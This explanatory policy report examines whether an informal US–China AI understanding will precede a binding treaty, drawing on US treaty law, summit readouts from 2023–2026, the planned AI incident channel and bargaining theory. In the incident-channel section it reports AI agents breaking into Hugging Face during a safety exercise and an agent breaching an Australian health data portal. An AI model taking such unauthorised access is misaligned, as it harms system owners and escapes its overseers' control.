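# Whether an informal AI agreement among the United States, its allies and China will come before a treaty

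## What counts as an informal agreement, and what counts as a treaty?

In November 2023 the United States and China recognised a need to talk about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and six months later they held a first official dialogue in Geneva (Camp and Bachman, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). By November 2026 the two presidents had discussed the subject in person. One forecast is that the United States and its allies will first agree informally on what to seek from China, the US president will then reach an understanding with Beijing that creates no legal obligations, and a treaty will come last, if at all.

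The allies are those whose chips, models, money or votes matter to a deal, chiefly Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Union, with Taiwan as a partner. The US bloc is the United States together with these allies and Taiwan. A common position is an informal understanding within the bloc about what to ask of China.

Governments may not follow that order. A president can deal with Beijing directly and ask the allies to join afterwards, or allied officials can work out their aims while American and Chinese officials are already negotiating. Washington and Beijing may want nothing more than an informal understanding, or governments might go straight to a binding text after a grave accident. The forecast is about sequence, so its first two parts can come true even if the Senate never votes on a treaty. It fails if a treaty comes first, and fails in part if Washington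 and Beijing reach their understanding before the allies reach theirs.

### What there is to negotiate

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, but the Trump administration uses the phrase for AI in general. Trump has said that all US documents will use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A US document about "SI incidents" may therefore concern ordinary software. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline*, which does not commit China to using the term.

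Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It is a matter for diplomacy because the damage can spread beyond the country that built the system. Software crosses borders easily, as do diseases and cyberattacks prepared with a model's help. A government that requires caution only from its own developers is still exposed to risks from developers elsewhere, and it may fall behind while it waits. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, compares this to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear escalation because both expected it to be devastating. He argues that the American and Chinese governments both have an interest in keeping advanced AI from acting in ways its creators did not intend. But he also sees limits to this shared interest. AI that finds unknown software flaws or persuades people unusually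 well is useful to armies and spies, and he thinks neither country is likely to give up its own ability to use it.

To limit AI, governments need something they can count. A trained model is a file that people can copy and hide, but the specialised chips that train and run frontier models are physical goods that very few companies can make. The most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, with memory from South Korea and lithography machines from the Netherlands. Developers install them by the tens of thousands in data centres that need large buildings, cooling and as much electricity as a town. Governments already regulate this trade. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in November 2026, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Chips are easier to count than algorithms,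 but the total does not reveal what anyone is computing on them, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

### The legal forms open to Washington

Lawyers use the word "treaty" in two senses. In international law it covers any binding agreement between states. In US domestic law it generally means a binding agreement to which the Senate has consented by a two-thirds majority, as Mulligan explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a guide for Congress. The forecast uses the narrower, American sense, but a Chinese or European official may call something a treaty even if the US president could conclude it without the Senate's consent.

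A president has four main forms to choose from.

| Form | Who must consent | How fast | How the United States leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting (67 if all 100 vote); the president then ratifies | From a few months to decades | The president gives notice, in modern practice without a vote |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Both houses, through ordinary legislation, before or after signature | Months, unless Congress has authorised it in advance | As the statute provides; presidents claim they may leave alone if it sets no limit |
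| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | On signature, if the text so provides | The president decides |
| Non-binding political commitment | The president or officials acting for him | As soon as the leaders agree | The president decides, and breaks no international law by leaving |

The Senate has no deadline for acting on treaties. It approved the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union on missile defences about ten weeks after signature, but the United States did not ratify the 1948 Genocide Convention until 1988. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify the treaty. If it amends the text, the other country must agree to the change. China may therefore reach a deal with American negotiators and then have the Senate send it back with changes.

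An agreement approved by both houses of Congress is technically a kind of executive agreement, but politically it differs from one the president makes alone. It doesn't need the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty does, though most bills still need 60 Senate votes to reach a final vote. In arms control, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year interim agreement on offensive weapons on the same day as the missile-defence treaty, and Congress approved the interim agreement by statute about four months later.

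Most binding US agreements with other countries are executive agreements; Mulligan cites estimates that they make up more than 90 percent of US international agreements. Some rest on an earlier treaty or statute. Others rest on the president's constitutional powers alone, and these are legally weaker when the subject is not clearly within those powers. If Congress opposes such an agreement, the courts might not give effect to it. A binding AI agreement that covered private companies, trade and defence at once would invite a dispute over the president's authority.

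A political commitment needs no vote, and it can still carry weight. The best-known case is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises on borders, human rights and much else without binding themselves in law. But a president can also leave a political commitment on his own decision, as Trump did in 2018 with the nuclear deal that Barack Obama's administration had concluded with Iran in 2015. Congress had passed a law in 2015 requiring the administration to send it any nuclear agreement with Iran, binding or not, so that it could consider disapproval. It could pass a similar law for AI agreements.

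The last column of the table varies less than one might expect. A Senate vote makes an agreement harder to enter and gives it a higher standing in US law, but in current practice it does not stop a later president from leaving. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own since the early twentieth century, and federal courts have dismissed challenges to several withdrawals without deciding who holds the power. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that Congress could not even require advance notice of a withdrawal.

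State Department lawyers use the federal regulation *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023) to decide whether a document is an informal agreement or a treaty, whatever its title. They ask above all whether the parties intended it to be legally binding. They also consider whether the wording is specific enough to judge performance. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of language that is too vague. A memorandum of understanding can therefore be binding, and a document that two presidents sign in public can be a statement of political intent.

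### What the president must tell Congress

The president can make a non-binding commitment without anyone's vote, so Congress has tried to make sure it is told about such commitments. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of binding agreements made without the Senate's approval. In 2022 Congress extended the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments". Each month the Secretary must now send the texts, with the legal authority for each, to the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees, and the State Department must later publish many of them (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, 2026).

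An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or the ranking minority member of either committee requests it in writing, so the opposition party can make an instrument qualify. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee made such a request about detention arrangements with El Salvador, and the administration then submitted the diplomatic notes.

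The State Department's recent reports cover important matters, including the memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026 and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. For every non-binding instrument in its published reports through July 2026, the department cited only the president's constitutional authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs.

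A non-binding AI understanding with China would very likely count as significant. Several gaps could nevertheless keep it, or a common position among the allies, out of the monthly report:

- The duty covers finished instruments, so the administration need not report drafts or talks in progress.
- Instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The test is the authority the government relies on, which is how an understanding about military AI could still appear in the State Department's reports.
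- The State Department will mostly not submit a text recording the general outcomes of a meeting between senior officials if it publishes that text within 30 days.
- Officials must put a binding oral agreement into writing. The Act contains no such express rule for a non-binding one, and the Congressional Research Service regards the duty as unclear.

The gap for oral understandings may already apply to a real case. On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no announced details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. If the two men have only spoken, there may be nothing to send. The Act imposes a duty to inform, so failing to report an understanding does not change its status.

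### Approval in Beijing and the allied capitals

China's cabinet, the State Council, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. The Communist Party leads both bodies, so they are unlikely to reject a treaty that Xi supports. Almost all the uncertainty about ratification is therefore on the American side.

Allied parliaments have a say over binding texts. The British government must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can object and delay ratification. Japan's Diet approves treaties, and the lower house prevails if the chambers disagree. South Korea's National Assembly consents to certain kinds of treaty, including those on security, and the Dutch parliament can approve a treaty tacitly by letting a deadline pass. In the EU, the Council, which represents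 the member governments, concludes agreements, often after the European Parliament consents. Member states may also have to ratify an agreement if its subject falls partly within their own powers. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state, and the two deal with each other through nominally private institutes. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan as a party to any agreement.

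Ministers can mostly avoid these procedures by keeping a common position non-binding. The EU is a partial exception, because the European Commission needs the Council's approval even to make a political commitment on the Union's behalf. Large groups of countries can also make non-binding commitments. Camp and Bachman count 55 countries that endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI.

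### How much an agreement has to contain

The forecast needs to classify agreements by content as well as legal form, because an informal agreement can contain more than a treaty does. The lowest level is a joint statement of a shared principle, such as that humans should stay in control of AI. The next level is a commitment on conduct, which is a promise to do or not do something specific. The highest level is a limit on development, which is a cap or a pause on building more capable AI.

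Whether the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026 produced an informal agreement depends on the level of agreement required. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". It also carries an account from China's state news agency, Xinhua, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". If a shared principle is enough, an informal agreement with China has come before any treaty, but it is still unclear whether a common position came before that agreement.

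The answer is less clear if an agreement must include a commitment on conduct. Bessent described something close to a rule for armed forces, while Xi was reported as stating an aim. Both governments have confirmed one small promise on conduct from the September summit, to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Whether that completes the second step depends on whether the step requires restraint in how either country uses AI. There is no agreement on limits to development. KJZZ reported that the "joint guardrails" Trump announced after Shenzhen came without any details, and the forecast is still open at that level.

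How much an agreement demands also limits the form it can take. A 1961 US law generally bars the government from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or further legislation, and the Senate has declared in approving several arms control treaties that it would consider such obligations only as treaties. Whether frontier models or the chips behind them count as "armaments" is untested. A president could try to avoid the question by making the limit a political commitment, which is not legally binding. But that commitment would not bind the private companies that build America's frontier models either. To hold them to a cap agreed with Beijing, the president would need powers that Congress had already granted, or a new statute.

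## What have the United States and China already agreed about AI?

The United States and China have not announced a bilateral document on AI. What they have agreed is recorded in a declaration that many countries joined, in the summaries each government publishes after a meeting (called readouts), and in remarks to journalists. A sentence that both governments publish carries more weight than a remark on television, because each can later hold the other to it. The remark may reflect only one participant's understanding of the conversation.

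### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The Bletchley Declaration was the first major international text on frontier AI that both the United States and China endorsed. Britain published it on 1 November 2023 at an AI safety summit. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, among them Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not, and resolved to identify and study the risks together. The declaration is a joint statement, because none of them promised to build or use AI differently.

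Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which summarises the two governments' separate accounts. The American officials called the discussion "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese officials also called it constructive, and objected to US controls on chip exports.

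The two governments sent different kinds of officials to Geneva. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included specialists in AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the technical ministries. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, Beijing could consider a dialogue useful even if it never led to a rule. The Geneva meeting ranks below a joint statement as a form of agreement, because the two governments agreed only to talk.

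In 2024 they also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI in the UN General Assembly, which are recommendations and bind nobody.

Biden and Xi went further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's readout contained a matching sentence. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike. The statement comes close to a commitment on conduct because its subject is far narrower than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It is still best classed as a joint statement, since the leaders affirmed a need without promising any action. They did not explain what counts as human control when, for example, an officer has a few minutes to act on an AI system's warning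 of incoming missiles, and they did not offer each other any means of verification.

The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. A month later, China signed the statement of an international AI summit in Paris, but the new Trump administration declined to. Geopolitechs describes the administration as lukewarm about reviving the dialogue and says chip exports and computing power dominated the two governments' discussions of AI.

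### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the talks. The White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), was published on 17 May and opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The official announcement about AI came from Beijing on 19 May, when a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs noted at the time that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue.

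Trump and Bessent confirmed the talks only in interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. That aim is narrower than preventing a loss of control, and it requires no restraint from either government. When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said that it "could be" and that he wanted some, but that they were hard to propose while the countries were competing. The Beijing summit therefore produced an agreement to talk, as the San Francisco meeting had two and a half years earlier.

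Officials then took four months to prepare something more specific. In July, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration would take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI (*US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, eNCA, 2026). Bessent focused on creating that channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

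### The two September texts

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xinhua published China's list of outcomes on 26 September, in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table sets the Chinese wording beside the American wording quoted in The Korea Times.

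| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese outcome list |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
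| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The texts match so closely, sentence by sentence, that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together before each government published its own version. Governments use this method when they want to share a commitment without signing anything. It also let the two governments leave a disagreement over what to call the systems unresolved. In practice their two terms probably cover the same systems. A treaty would need a defined common term, or at least a clause stating that the two terms mean the same thing.

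The other differences are small. The American text treats the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text records an agreement to create it. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments count an earlier one, perhaps the talks of 20 September.

Xi and Trump also spoke about AI in more general terms at their talks on 24 September. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should not guard against each other and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that humans must keep control of it. According to the same readout, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. In public, however, Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times'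 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications. The memorandum could matter for AI if one country mistook the other's malfunctioning system for a military attack, but neither source links it to the incident channel.

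### What the incident channel still lacks

The two governments promised only to create the channel. In the published texts, neither agreed to use it, to report any particular event or to answer when the other calls. Calls on existing lines between the two countries have gone unanswered before, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

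Berkowitz said in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each government would tell the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, disagreed about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that takes actions on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

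The choice between these thresholds would determine how often the two governments used the channel. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise earlier in 2026. Triolo's threshold might have required Washington to tell Beijing about the break-in, while Chan's probably would not have unless the damage had spread. A low threshold gives earlier warning but requires a government to reveal more about its companies' most advanced systems and their faults.

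Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. This matters because a government has reason to warn others about an accident it cannot contain, but not to announce its own attack. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons. The published sentences do not distinguish between accidents and attacks or name the officials who would receive a call.

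Triolo listed practical steps that have to come first. Each government would need domestic rules requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents, because officials can only share what they know about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes. He also thought the channel would last only if each government could trust the other with sensitive information. The September texts do not cover these steps or the need for trust.

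The texts contain no verification either. If one government stays silent about an incident it promised to report, the other may learn of it only when the damage crosses the border or a journalist or researcher uncovers it. The texts also leave out allied governments. According to VOA, Australia found that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia could neither receive nor send a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. The texts place no limit on how capable a model either country may build.

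Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint harder to negotiate. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

### What each government said about Shenzhen

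On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the new dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. An exchange of testing methods would have been more concrete than anything in the September texts. News reports of what Bessent, Trump and Beijing said after the summit do not mention such an exchange.

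Bessent instead told CNBC on 20 November about an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from that interview, and they differ in scope:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, this covers every target that a drone selects.
- SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which leaves minor ones open.
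- No "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved. A commander could satisfy this by approving an operation at the start and leaving the rest to machines.

Neither "major" nor "involved" has a published definition. The broadest reading would be hard to reconcile with American plans. Frudd (2026) reports in the Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd adds that two bills to preserve human judgment in military AI have been before the Senate since June without passing. The narrowest reading would require little change, since presidents and generals already decide whether to launch major operations.

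Trump spoke more about regulation than about weapons. On 19 November he told NBC that he and Xi agreed it would be good to set at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports, but not regulation that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared the same day. Trump's positions are compatible if he accepts rules between the two leading powers but not for everyone.

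Trump told reporters in the White House briefing room on 20 November that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ. He was announcing an intention to agree on guardrails, but this was still a big change from his remark in May that competition made them hard to propose. KJZZ notes that he was under pressure at the time over growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

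The Chinese account is more general than Bessent's. Besides Xi's appeal to keep AI under human control, it includes a pledge by both governments to cooperate more on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. This does not contradict Bessent's account, because human control of AI could include human control of weapons. But reports of the Chinese account contain no rule about military operations, and the US government had not released its own account when NDTV published its article. The most specific claim about Shenzhen therefore depends on Bessent's interview alone. The Lima principle on nuclear weapons is better documented, because both governments published it.

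No joint text on AI from Shenzhen has appeared, although Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint "Declaration Toward Peace" after a three-way meeting that day. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the declaration reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The article's description of the declaration does not mention AI. Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which might in time include AI, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*.

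### The November exchange and the December summit

It is not clear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and VOA expected the next round around or during the summit there. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic goal was to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks. The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, and the governments could count that as the exchange, because the September texts don't specify who must attend or what it must cover. But reports up to 22 November don't mention a separate session of officials, and neither government had publicly claimed to have held one.

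Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. That would be an obvious occasion to define the "joint guardrails", but Trump has set no date for them, and neither government has announced that Miami will settle anything about AI. Trade is more urgent. Bessent said in September that the two countries had extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by two months, Mint reported. It will lapse around 10 January unless they renew it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Xi's officials needed to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further American export controls. A bargain over chips could affect AI more than a statement of principle would, even if neither government called it an AI agreement.

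### How far the informal step has gone

If a joint statement counts as an informal agreement, the United States and China reached one before Trump returned to office. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and at Lima both published the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 both also supported human control of AI more widely, but not in shared wording. It is doubtful whether the United States and its allies agreed on a common position first. The allies joined the Bletchley Declaration together with China, and its text doesn't indicate that they had already settled what to ask of Beijing. The allies had no part in the Lima statement.

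The step is not yet a complete commitment on conduct. There is no public evidence that the incident channel is operating, and the two governments have not said when they would use it. The channel still needs a threshold for use and named staff on each side. Bessent's rule on military decisions would be a second and more important commitment if China confirmed it. A matching sentence from Beijing would be enough, as it was after Lima.

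The allies are not involved at this level either. Trump met allied leaders in Manila just before he flew to China, and KJZZ's account of the trip mentions a trade agreement with Thailand but no common position on AI. If the channel starts working before the allies agree on a common position, the second part of the forecast will come true before the first.

Neither government has publicly offered to cap the size or capability of its models or to pause their training. American chip restrictions constrain Chinese developers, but Washington imposed them alone and Beijing wants them removed. Bessent also distinguished military safeguards from the race to build better models, telling CNBC that the rule on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead".

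## Why would rivals start with an informal agreement?

So far, the United States and China have reached their understandings on AI without signing a bilateral document. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. He argues that a treaty makes a promise more credible because each government stakes its country's reputation on keeping it. Governments choose an informal agreement when they do not want to make such a visible pledge. An informal agreement also lets them avoid a ratification fight, settle a matter quickly and quietly, and later change or even abandon the deal.

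Easy revision matters for AI because a rule's definition of the systems it covers can quickly go out of date. Officials might define them by the computing power developers use in training, but as algorithms improve, that threshold would soon cover the wrong systems. Two governments can replace a number in a non-binding text by exchanging letters, whereas a change to a treaty may have to go back to the Senate. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023), however, describes a Defense Department practice of signing a binding umbrella agreement on matters such as liability and property rights, then adding non-binding annexes for particular programmes. An AI treaty could put its thresholds in an annex in the same way, so fast technical change is only a weak reason to do without a treaty.

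Secrecy is a less certain advantage of an informal agreement. A government would rather report its companies' AI faults in private, but developers cannot follow an agreement they do not know about, and the US administration must report many non-binding instruments to Congress.

### How often Washington makes non-binding agreements

Bradley and colleagues built the first databases of American non-binding agreements. One holds more than 800 joint statements and communiqués, mostly from the White House and the State Department, and the other holds more than 2,400 formal agreements. The formal agreements often look like treaties, with numbered articles and exit clauses, but the governments do not intend them to be legally binding. Many were unpublished, so the researchers filed information requests with more than twenty agencies and sued three departments.

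Binding agreements have become rarer. Bill Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush's about 12 and Barack Obama's about five. Trump sent five in the first three and a half years of his first term, and Joe Biden had sent three by the end of 2022. Presidents also make fewer executive agreements. Clinton averaged 257 a year and Obama 148.

The missing treaties did not necessarily all become non-binding agreements. Bradley and colleagues warn that their collection is incomplete and that older agency records are harder to find, which would make recent agreements look more numerous by comparison. Many of the agreements are routine. Of the formal ones, 57 percent provide for cooperation between regulators and 53 percent for exchanging information. An AI incident channel would be ordinary among them, but a limit on AI development would be very unusual.

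About 20 percent of the formal agreements refer to inspections, but this is weak evidence that non-binding verification is common. The figure comes from a search for key terms, and many of the inspections are probably of factories, since the department that oversees food and drug safety accounts for about 200 agreements. Still, many non-binding agreements concern security. Defence is the main subject of 28 percent of the joint statements, close to its 25 percent share of binding executive agreements. The Defense Department made 540 of the formal agreements, more than any other agency.

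The databases leave out coordinated statements whose wording differs, the method Washington and Beijing used for AI in September 2026. Bradley and colleagues did not count the 2015 statements in which Obama and Xi announced an understanding on cybersecurity, for example, though they believe an undisclosed agreement lies behind them. Their definition would probably exclude the two September texts as well, so the counts understate how often states use the kind of informal agreement that matters most here.

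### Legal force, precision and depth

Governments make several choices at once when they make an agreement informal. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) distinguish obligation (whether a promise is legally binding), precision (how exactly the text defines the required conduct) and delegation (the authority governments give a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules). Each can be high or low independently of the others. Abbott and Snidal see advantages in "hard" law, which is high on all three, but find that governments often prefer softer combinations.

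Uncertainty over thresholds is a reason to keep an AI agreement imprecise. The two governments could begin with a general duty to warn of AI incidents, even in a binding text, and define it after a few real cases. Distrust of inspectors is a reason to delegate little authority. A reason to make the agreement non-binding is that officials may doubt they can keep their promises. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Bradley and colleagues that her agency prefers non-binding agreements because it would not be in breach if Congress cut its funding. An American president who promised to restrain private AI companies without a statute authorizing him to do so would have a similar reason for caution.

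In 2005 the law professor Kal Raustiala argued that governments trade off an agreement's depth, or how far it requires them to change what they would otherwise have done, against whether it is legally binding. They may accept a demanding pledge if it does not bind them, or insist on a binding text and keep its demands modest. The Paris Agreement on climate change combines binding and non-binding terms. The agreement itself is binding, but according to Bradley and colleagues, the Obama administration had the duty to meet emissions targets written with "should" instead of "shall".

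Because of this trade, comparing an informal agreement with a treaty is misleading unless both contain the same commitments. The Senate might approve a treaty that only required each government to answer an emergency line before the two presidents agreed, even informally, to pause the training of larger models. The forecast that informal agreement comes first is most plausible for a single promise that is later made binding, and less plausible as a rule that all informal agreements come before all binding ones.

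The two countries' relative power may also favor informality. Koremenos (2011) quotes a study by Cogan, who argues that governments use informal agreements to take account of differences in power that they cannot acknowledge formally. "Joint guardrails" from the two leading AI powers would affect many countries that had no vote on them. Those countries would be likely to object to a treaty that wrote this privilege into law, but two presidents can act on it without one. Koremenos also urges caution about the whole body of theory because, to her knowledge in 2011, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's insights.

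### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

Two governments can fail to agree even when both would gain. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explains this by dividing cooperation into two stages. The governments first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and then each has to stop the other from cheating.

In his model, two countries choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. In the first stage, each holds out until one gives in, and both lose from the delay. In the second stage, either country can gain for a while by cheating, until the other notices and ends cooperation for good. A deal is easier to sustain if leaders care about the future, detect cheating quickly, gain little from it and would lose a lot without a deal.

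Earlier theorists had concluded that leaders who care about the future find it easier to cooperate. Fearon agrees that they are more likely to keep a deal, but finds that they may take longer to reach one. The better deal is worth more to them because they count its benefits over many years, and a year of waiting costs them relatively little. If neither country gives in at once, the average delay is:

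average delay = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x and y are the yearly values of the two deals to the country that prefers x, r is the yearly rate at which leaders discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each country loses every year without a deal. Fearon gives an example in which winning the argument leaves a country 20 percent better off than losing it (x = 1, y = 0, and c₁ = c₂ = 5). If leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year, the average delay is one year, and the countries settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. At 5 percent, the average delay is two years, and the chance of settling in the first year is 39 percent. If the rate stays at 10 percent and the yearly loss from having no deal doubles, the average delay falls to six months. A serious AI accident could speed up negotiations by making the lack of rules more harmful to both countries.

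The expected length of the deal has a similar effect. Governments have less reason to hold out for perfect terms if they expect to revise them in two years than if the terms will last for decades. Trump and Xi could therefore settle an informal rule on military AI sooner than a permanent one. But Fearon's argument is about how long leaders expect a deal to last, so a treaty that expired after three years would have the same advantage. Fearon also notes that repeated bargaining creates precedents, and an informal deal would lose the advantage if both governments expected it to become the model for a treaty. Chinese officials who thought a temporary rule on chips would become permanent might bargain over it as hard as over a treaty.

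The model also allows only two deals. Fearon concedes that when negotiators can compromise between the two, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience causes delay.

### What weak verification does to the bargaining

If leaders believe they could not detect cheating, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make monitoring possible, accept vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. American and Chinese statements on AI since 2023 fit the second prediction well, but they are only modest support for the theory because they would look much the same if neither government wanted a limit on any terms. The prediction also gives a less hopeful reason to expect an informal agreement first, which is that governments may be unable to enforce anything stronger. A vague statement issued for that reason will not lead to a treaty unless monitoring improves.

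Retaliation may also be a poor way to enforce an AI agreement. A threat to end cooperation deters cheating only if carrying it out would still hurt the cheater. If a year of secret training gave one country a lasting lead, the other would have less bargaining power by the time it found out. Fearon regards this as a separate problem, and says that tit-for-tat threats may not solve it. This problem is a reason to begin with promises that would change little if broken, such as promises to warn each other of accidents, whether they are informal or part of a treaty.

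Enforcement may be a bigger obstacle than it appears from the records of negotiations, because governments seldom negotiate seriously over deals they think they cannot enforce. Drezner (2000) examined economic sanctions that several countries impose together and found that problems with enforcement, rather than bargaining, undermined them. Private businesses broke the sanctions for profit, or governments went back on their promises. A limit on AI development would face a similar danger, since private developers would profit from evading it. The two governments might reach an informal agreement quickly and still fail to enforce it.

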